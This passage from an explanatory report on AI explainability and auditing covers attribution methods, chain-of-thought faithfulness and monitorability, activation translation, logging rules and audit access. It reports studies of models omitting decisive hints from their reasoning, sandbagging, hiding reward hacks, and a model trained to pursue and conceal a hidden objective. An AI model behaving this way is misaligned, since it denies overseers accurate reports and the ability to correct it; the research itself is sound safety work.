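More recent benchmarks try to fix these tests. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the network on images with random parts hidden, so that it can handle missing regions without learning anything from the explanation under test. To check the test itself, they make a good attribution method progressively worse and see whether the scores rank the versions correctly. Their scores did this better than earlier ones. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Emami and colleagues, 2025) instead uses small models whose inner workings are known, including models with interacting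 features or effects that cancel out, so researchers can compare an attribution directly with the correct one. This is the most convincing kind of test, but it can't be run on the runway network because nobody knows the correct attributions for that network.

### What attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these problems can't be solved by a better formula of the same type. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

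- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get by itself.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Models with a single feature are enough to show the problem. Suppose three such models all output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1.

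| Model | How the output changes as the input goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | Rises to 1.5 at 0.75, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | No change |

Completeness requires each of the three attributions to be 1 − 0 = 1. Someone who takes a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output is right about A but wrong about B and C.

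In the general theorem, a user looks at the attribution and decides between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Sensitivity is the user's lowest chance of being right about any model with the second behaviour, and specificity is the lowest chance for any model with the first. For every rule the user could apply to the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

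A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every "falling" model must be wrong at least 90% of the time for some "rising" models. Tossing a coin is right half the time for both kinds, so no rule guarantees a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image does this when the question concerns slight changes to a daylight photograph. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour further away. Networks of rectified linear units can do this unless they are very small.

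This is a worst-case result, however, and training doesn't produce arbitrary networks, so the attributions could still be informative about the networks people build. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used the attributions to infer whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that only use the model's behavior near the input, such as plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

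The image results are less damaging than they sound, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and sampled ten of them, and engineers rarely ask what a single pixel does. The tabular results are more serious, because each feature is something a user would ask about.

If the model is linear, the usual explanation methods all recover its behaviour exactly. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient shows its effect. Otherwise, one can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If it can, each randomly chosen change has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five runs have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). For ten features at once, the chance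 per run falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 10,000, and it takes roughly 20,000 runs to be 90% sure.

The number of runs grows too fast for this to work on every pixel of a runway image. But an investigator who suspects that tyre marks shifted the network's estimate of a runway corner can digitally remove the marks and run the network again to see whether the estimate moves back. This takes only a few runs and shows whether the marks caused the shift, provided the edited image still looks realistic.

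*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. For example, if edge lines and threshold markings nearly always appear together in the training images, one training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the lines, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the markings. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two networks, so it couldn't be stable. The core proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. One solution is to report a tie between such features, which gives up completeness but isn't misleading.

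### Measuring explanations with people

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail to help. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation, which would look like this for the runway network:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and the real task. Pilots would fly simulated approaches with and without explanations, and researchers would count how often they abandoned the bad ones.
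- Human-grounded evaluation uses people and a simpler task. Volunteers without flight training might look at a map and predict which way a corner would move if a shadow disappeared.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the number of patches in the explanation.

The first is the most expensive and the most relevant to a certifier. The last has little value unless earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in predicts how well people do.

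*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Different participants saw different versions of the model, which gave identical predictions but used either two or eight features, with their internal workings either visible or hidden.

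People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake, they were also worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

The participants were volunteers pricing apartments, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be for trained pilots. But participants saw the model itself, so the explanations were completely faithful, and these explanations still made one important task harder.

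Few researchers run such experiments. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting an evaluation with people, and only 128, or 0.7%, had carried out a human study. The keyword search may have missed some studies, and a tool meant only for debugging may not need a large trial. Even if the true share were several times higher, most methods would still have no evidence that they help anyone.

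The TAID Working Group's defence annex proposes a measure that needs no participants. It estimates how explainable a piece of information is by how relevant it is to answering a fixed set of "archetypal questions". For the runway network, these might include why it placed a corner where it did and when its output is unreliable. A fixed list makes it easy to compare two products. It also exposes omissions, because a manual with nothing to help answer the question about unreliable outputs should get a lower score.

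An explanation can be relevant to a question and still be false. "The network moved the corner because of tyre marks" is just as relevant when the real cause was a shadow. The measure could therefore give a high score to a fluent, detailed and false account, which matters more now that language models can write such accounts about their own answers. A better version would include questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether the corner would move back if the tyre marks were removed. The annex's entry for interpretability is weaker still, because under "metrics" it refers readers to LIME and another method, but LIME produces explanations and doesn't measure their quality.

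### Are explanations evidence of safety?

EASA regards explainability as a key property for any safety-related AI system. The best argument for this view is that explanations have exposed faults that accuracy figures can miss. In a well-known demonstration, a classifier that appeared to tell huskies from wolves was really detecting snow in the background. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. A plausible reason is that its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. An engineer who learns this knows to collect better images, which might not be clear from the error rate alone.

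Explanations are particularly valuable for checking data because test images often share the faults of the training images. If every wolf in both sets stands in snow, the classifier will pass its tests and fail on a wolf in a green field. An explanation can provide evidence that the images don't represent the conditions in service. Cima and colleagues recommend using explanations as an extra check on the data.

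Critics reply that a reassuring explanation proves very little. People tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe, so an engineer who sees a map highlighting the runway may stop looking for problems. Researchers can also generate many pictures of what a network responds to and publish the most readable ones. Cima and colleagues, otherwise sympathetic to these methods, warn that using them blindly can lead to "an incorrect sense of additional confidence". Bilodeau and colleagues add that methods such as SHAP may be no more reliable than guessing for deciding whether a model depends on a feature.

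Cima and colleagues also argue, more surprisingly, that good data, a disciplined development process and statistical guarantees already explain the whole system, and do so better than anybody can explain complex human decisions. This seems to stretch the word "explain". Such evidence may show why the network should place most corners correctly, but it doesn't show why the network put a particular corner on the taxiway, which is what an investigator will ask.

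An explanation is much better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. If a map suggests that the network relies on tyre marks, engineers can confirm the fault by editing the image and running the network again, even if the map isn't faithful in general. But if a thousand maps all highlight the runway, the network may still fail on the next image, and the maps don't give an upper limit on how often it will fail. Similarly, noisy patterns in a network's first layer can be a sign of too little training, but clean patterns don't show that the training succeeded.

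An assurance case can cite explanations as part of the search for faults, along with a record of what engineers found and fixed, but it shouldn't cite them in place of tests or proofs. EASA's guidance is consistent with this, since it makes confidence in the network's performance and intended behaviour a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" otherwise.

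## Does a language model's written reasoning explain its answers?

The runway network outputs only four points, so engineers must build its explanations separately. A large language model, which produces text one short piece at a time, can output an account of its reasoning along with its answer. If asked for 17 × 24, it may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and many leading models now produce one before they answer.

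As an explanation, a chain of thought has one advantage over a coloured map that a separate tool draws afterwards. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so writing 340 + 68 can help it produce 408. But each word also depends on billions of calculations whose intermediate results, called activations, never appear in the text. Something in the question can therefore influence the answer without appearing in the written steps.

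*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) splits faithfulness into three conditions. Roughly, the text must contain enough to settle the answer (sufficiency), nothing important in the question may bypass the text (completeness), and the answer must depend on the text (necessity). A text can meet one condition without meeting another. For example, correct working is sufficient but not necessary if the model would have answered 408 whatever it wrote first.

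### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can detect relevant behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from the evidence a model leaves. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. Suppose a model does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The text no longer reflects the whole computation, but any reader who can multiply can still follow it. Monitoring fails if relevant information is missing and the reader can't fill it in, or if it is present in a form the reader can't understand.

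The reader, or monitor, is usually a second language model. Guan and colleagues score it by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0.

Researchers at OpenAI care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because they consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure. This makes sense for someone who wants to stop misbehaviour, but an accident investigator needs to know what caused a mistake. If the mistake was in a step the model left out of its written reasoning, the investigator can see that a later line is wrong but has to guess why.

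### The hint experiment

Researchers can't list everything that influenced an answer, but they can add one influence themselves and look for it in the text. Suppose an investigator gives a language model the file on a misplaced runway corner and asks which of four causes is the most likely. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Ask the question and record the answer, say tyre marks.
2. Add a hint that points to another option, such as "A professor thinks the cause was glare", and ask again.
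3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to glare.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

If 50 of 200 questions remain after step 3 and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of them, the rate is 40%. In the other 30, the reasoning might discuss the angle of the sun at length but omit the hint that changed the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one version, the models saw worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, the question included a remark suggesting a particular answer. Across 13 tasks, the suggested answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the (A) pattern had a smaller effect. In their written reasoning, the models often argued for the wrong options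 and almost never mentioned the remark or the pattern that had influenced them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates depend on which hints the researchers chose, so they don't measure how much written reasoning is faithful in general. But they are good evidence that fluent reasoning can omit the factor that decided the answer.

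Step 3 has a weakness, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Some answers would have changed to glare without any hint, and there is no reason for the text to mention the professor in those cases. Guan and colleagues therefore ask each question 30 times with the hint (or whatever else they are testing) and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect as

effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

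where *p*₁ is the share of hinted runs that show the behaviour and *p*₀ is the share of unhinted runs that do. Even this isn't enough, since about half of the questions on which the hint has no effect will show a small positive difference by luck. So they use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether to keep a question, and the remaining 12 to measure monitorability. They keep it if the difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move it. If glare is the answer in 9 of 18 hinted runs and 3 of 18 unhinted ones, the difference is 0.33, the standard error is about 0.15, and the question stays. With 7 instead of 9, it goes.

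This correction changed at least one conclusion. Late in training, one OpenAI model had largely stopped sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, in tests for that behavior. Before the correction, the monitor was marked down for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened, so monitorability seemed to fall.

### Do easy hints make the test unfair?

A model can copy a professor's answer without any intermediate steps. Defenders of written reasoning argue that the hint experiment therefore tests a case where the model has the least need to write out its reasoning, and that dangerous behaviour would usually take more planning. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in 2025 with hints that took several steps to decode. The reasoning then almost always showed the model using the hint, because the model couldn't decode it without writing out the steps.

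This is probably the best reason to take written reasoning seriously. It suggests that a monitor can rely on the reasoning more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. This helps only if someone knows which tasks are that hard for the model being monitored.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also defends written reasoning, arguing that text that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. The researchers generated 128 answers to each question on three small models and calculated how likely a hint was to be mentioned at least once in a given number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the likelihood for the professor hint was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

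A figure near 90% could arise even if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A reader who saw only one text would then usually find no mention of the hint. An incident investigator can at least run the model again, but the new texts aren't the one that preceded the original answer.

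### Models that need to write less

The case for relying on written reasoning in hard tasks weakens if models learn to do those tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at two warning signs: how much a model can solve without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

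A language model's ability to reason without writing text improves as the base model, the version that exists before specialised training, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers want lower perplexity for its own sake, so this trend is hard to avoid. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without text. A model's control over its written reasoning can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and with training on text that other models produced.

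Neither sign measures monitorability directly, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write its reasoning out. But more direct evidence points the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

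Developers can also damage monitorability by rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that wasn't part of any product, the model's reasoning affected its reward. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning didn't affect the reward.

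Companies try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let this happen, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three models that they had deliberately made harder to monitor. However, reasoning can predict an answer well and still omit the reason for it. For example, reasoning that gives glare as the cause from the first line is highly informative about the answer "glare", whether or not it mentions the professor.

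### Translating activations into text

If the deciding factor isn't in the text, it may still be in the activations. For a language model these are long lists of numbers, which people can't read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further language models to translate them. The first turns an activation *h* into a description in English. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers, giving *ĥ*. Training both models reduces the error

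‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

An activation's numbers are hard to rebuild from a description that leaves out most of what the activation contains, so the first model learns to produce informative descriptions. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating some situations as tests when its own text didn't mention a test. The researchers used other methods to back up such findings.

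However, that formula doesn't reward a description for being true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that repeating the preceding text word for word would also make it possible to rebuild the activation. The translators start out close to doing this, because their first round of training uses summaries of the preceding text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they also make false claims about the model's input, and that more training of the original kind doesn't make these claims less frequent.

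Bazzani and Mossing did reduce it by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that the translations can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from translations of its own activations than from the essay. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the essay alone, so such translations may add less for stronger models.

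Their version of the hint experiment gave a less encouraging result. Qwen3-8B saw 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again, to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge model then had to determine the same thing from a translation of the activation at the square. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of the translator's training, and the researchers' changes to the method helped little.

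They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a translation could show that the professor's opinion was in the model's calculations, but not whether the answer would have changed without it. To find that out, the investigator would still have to delete the sentence and run the model again.

Another limitation is that translating the activation at every word of a long transcript takes too much computation. Averaging activations over a longer passage reduces the computation and works well for a signal that persists. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result, for example, the translations revealed the invention more often if activations were averaged over spans up to about the length of the invented passage. But averaging can hide a signal that appears at only one point.

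Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence, which seems right given the false claims.

### What an assessor can conclude

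When written reasoning reveals a problem, an assessor should usually take it seriously. If a model writes that it chose glare because a professor favoured it, the assessor can ask the question, say, 30 times with the sentence about the professor's view and 30 times without it. A large difference in how often the model chooses glare confirms the influence, even if the written reasoning left out other factors.

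Written reasoning that shows no problems is harder to interpret. It is stronger evidence if the model needed to write it out to do the task, and an assessor can test this by making the model answer similar questions with no written reasoning. If accuracy drops from 90% to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, the model depends on the text, and important steps will probably appear there. If accuracy only drops to 88%, the text may contribute little to the answers. Either result applies only to the version tested. The assessor should also ask the developer whether the reasoning affected rewards during training, because this can't be determined from the finished model alone.

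Even the favourable result doesn't justify a claim that the model will never do something. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that no check that relies on a model's own language can be completely sound, because the model's internal calculations aren't in language. He recommends limits that work without anyone reading the model's reasoning. One is taint tracking, in which software labels all data that came from the model and blocks it from parts of the system it must never influence. A company could let a language model comment on the runway network's flight-test records while taint tracking prevents anything the model produces from changing them. The assessor can then verify that restriction as a property of ordinary software.

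## What makes a system auditable?

An audit depends on records, repeatability and access, and a company can offer any one of these without the others. Suppose an aircraft using the runway network touches down short of the runway, and an outside investigator wants to know why. Recordings of the approach would show what the camera captured and where the network put the runway's corners. To check those recordings, the investigator would need to run the same version of the network on the same images. If the corners were wrong, finding the cause might require access to the weights, the training images and the engineers who chose them.

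### What the law requires a system to record

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires every high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Aircraft equipment has its own safety law, so the article doesn't apply directly to the runway network, but it is the most prominent legal requirement of its kind. The logs have to capture events relevant to three purposes:

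- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has changed it so much that the original assessment no longer covers it
- helping the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor it after sale
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

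Two draft standards are meant to fill that gap. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the engineering of logs, and prEN 18229-1, from the European standards body CEN, connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this split as a deliberate way to avoid developing the same material twice.

The international draft, circulated in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. The last column applies them to the landing system.

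| Trigger | Examples in the draft | Possible entry for the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, user requests | The camera driver returns no image |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, inputs from outside the domain, model drift | The image is darker than the design domain allows |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions | The pilot turns the guidance off |

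CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, also counts an expected change that doesn't occur as an event. This is useful when a camera freezes, because a log that records only new images would have no entry for the failure.

The European draft ties the choice of events to log to risk management. A provider identifies hazardous situations, works out which events would help someone analyse each one, and sets the degree of traceability to match. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people could identify the harm and attribute it. Harm may be obvious at once, as in a crash, or stay hidden for years, as when an X-ray system misses a tumour. A different article of the Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs.

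The weakness of this method is that nobody chooses to log events for a hazard they haven't thought of. The international draft states that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and the European one requires providers to keep reassessing their choice. Where storage is cheap, it seems better to keep the raw input as well, so that investigators can examine questions that no engineer anticipated. At ten images per second, a three-minute approach produces about 1.4 gigabytes of uncompressed runway images, a small fraction of a memory card's capacity. The privacy and security risks of keeping this much data are small for runway images but substantial for images of faces.

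Logs also need protection from people who might want to alter them. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft calls for rules on who may read, write and delete logs, and for secure backups of legally required logs. Third parties would get access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them afterwards.

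Access rules alone don't stop the company from rewriting an embarrassing log entry. One remedy is to give each entry a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider each day, it can't alter earlier entries unnoticed, though it could still leave an event out of the log when it happens.

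Both standards were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The international one had reached its final draft by June, and the project page for the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. On 28 May 2026, CEN opened its enquiry on prEN 18229-1, during which national members comment and vote. CEN lists May 2027 for publication. Under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then leaves any comments for the next version, so the first edition could contain flaws reviewers had already pointed out.

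### What the logs showed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates such accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. For its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the driving system's own data and video from a camera facing the operator to establish the following sequence of events.

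| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as "other", using lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
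| 1.2 | The system again classifies her as a bicycle, now moving into the car's path, but its design holds back any braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left, at 39 mph |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could treat someone walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The system also wasn't designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians, according to a passage quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

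Timed data also allow investigators to estimate what would have happened if the system had acted differently. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing about 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from that speed. The car couldn't have stopped in time, but if it had braked hard at once, it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39.

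Even good logs take time to interpret. Two months after the crash, Fortune (2018) reported investigators' preliminary findings that the first detection came about six seconds before impact and that the classifications were, in order, unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. In the final report, the first classification was "vehicle".

The logs couldn't establish everything that mattered. They showed that the software had classified a person as a vehicle, but not why. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and the main evidence for that was the video. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, without fully replacing it. Investigators learn about such decisions from documents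 and interviews, not from sensor data.

### Running it again

A recorded set of corners is more convincing if an investigator can feed the recorded image to the network and get the same corners. To do this, the investigator has to know exactly which network was on board. Engineers can compute a hash of the weights, the code and every dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of a file, so it identifies the file more reliably than a name, which two different sets of weights can share. If engineers also give each training run its own identifier and record which files went into it, as the appliedAI Institute recommends, someone else can later reconstruct how they made the model.

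Making a system auditable takes discipline, because training is often improvised. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer who adjusts settings, tests the result and starts again until the performance is good enough, relying largely on intuition and experience. Developers also save effort by starting from other people's models and data. An auditor needs records of the abandoned runs as well as the successful one, because passing a test is weaker evidence after many attempts. The auditor also needs to know where the borrowed models and data came from, because an attacker can hide a fault in them.

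Retraining a network on the same records will often produce slightly different weights, because training uses random numbers and computers round their calculations. The company has to keep the original weights for accident investigations, since a retrained network can be equally accurate but rely on different features of the image.

A language model on a shared server may give different answers to the same prompt, even with the original weights and with its temperature set to zero. That setting removes random word choice by making the model always choose the most likely next piece of text, or token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines used this setting and asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

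All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change the choice, and the texts differed from that point on.

The Thinking Machines researchers found that such differences arise mainly from changes in how many users' requests a server processes together in a batch. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which graphics processors finish thousands of simultaneous additions. The software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. It may add eight numbers as two groups of four when the server is quiet, to use more of the processor, and in one sequence when the server is busy. Because of rounding, the totals can differ in the last digits,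 so a person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

To fix this, they rewrote the main operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. A company that handles millions of requests might not accept this slowdown for all its traffic, but it could keep a slower, repeatable setup for investigations.

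Without such a fix, an auditor who gets a different text from the logged one can't conclude that the company has swapped the model or edited the log. A better check is to feed the logged text back into the model and measure the probability it assigns to each token. "Queens" and "New York City" would both pass because their probabilities are nearly equal, but a token with a probability of one in a million would need an explanation.

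The runway network's computation is easier to repeat because the network processes one image at a time on a known computer. If the investigator uses another type of computer, the corners may differ by a tiny fraction of a pixel, so the comparison needs a stated tolerance.

### How much an auditor may see

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. Much outside testing of AI uses only the first kind below.

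| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal about the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Approaches on which the corners are wrong |
| White-box | Also inspect the weights and internal calculations, and retrain the model | Small changes to an image that would move a corner a long way |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code and data, and question staff | Wrongly marked corners in the training images from one airport |

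One advantage of having the weights, rather than only being able to query the network, is efficiency. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a corner's position responds to each of the 786,432 numbers in an image. With queries alone, the auditor would have to change one number at a time and run the network 786,432 times. With the weights, a single backward pass gives all those responses and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. The auditor can use them to search for harmful changes much more thoroughly. Formal verifiers also need the weights.

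Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that they cannot learn from the model's weights, such as whether the company saw a fault in testing and decided to accept it. The audited party also has a stake in the verdict and can choose which explanation to show, so auditors cannot take its explanation at face value and need outside information.

Companies object that wider access could leak valuable weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the company's premises under a legal agreement. This partly answers the objection, but an auditor who uses the company's interface has to trust that it connects to the right model.

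### A test with a planted fault

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can find a fault that a model has learned to hide. They gave a language model a secret aim and asked teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors instead of giving good answers. The researchers invented 52 such errors, for instance that reward models like recipes to contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They then built the model in stages:

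1. They trained it on made-up documents that described the errors as real research findings.
2. They trained it to exploit most of the errors, but kept a few out of this stage.
3. They trained it not to admit what it was doing.

The model later exploited those errors from the documents that it had never practised exploiting. This suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a list of habits.

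Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the data, provoking behaviour that might reveal the aim, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't find the aim.

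This is some of the most direct evidence that access matters, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. The teams with the data could also find the answer by searching it, because the researchers had written documents that contained it. A real fault may come from something missing from the data, such as a type of runway that doesn't appear in the images.

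AI systems can also audit other AI systems. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic's automated investigator found this same hidden aim in 13% of attempts. The figure rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Automated audits are much cheaper to repeat than a three-day investigation by a team of experts, and models have improved a great deal since then.

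In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company deserves. They define such an audit as a rigorous third-party check of the company's practices and its claims about safety and security, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

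A scale like this makes it harder for a company to advertise a week of querying as a full audit. The levels measure how thorough the audit was, not how safe the system is, so a dangerous model could receive an AAL-4 audit. The top level depends on tools for checking a company's statements without trusting the company, and some of those tools are still very expensive.

### Proving which model produced an output

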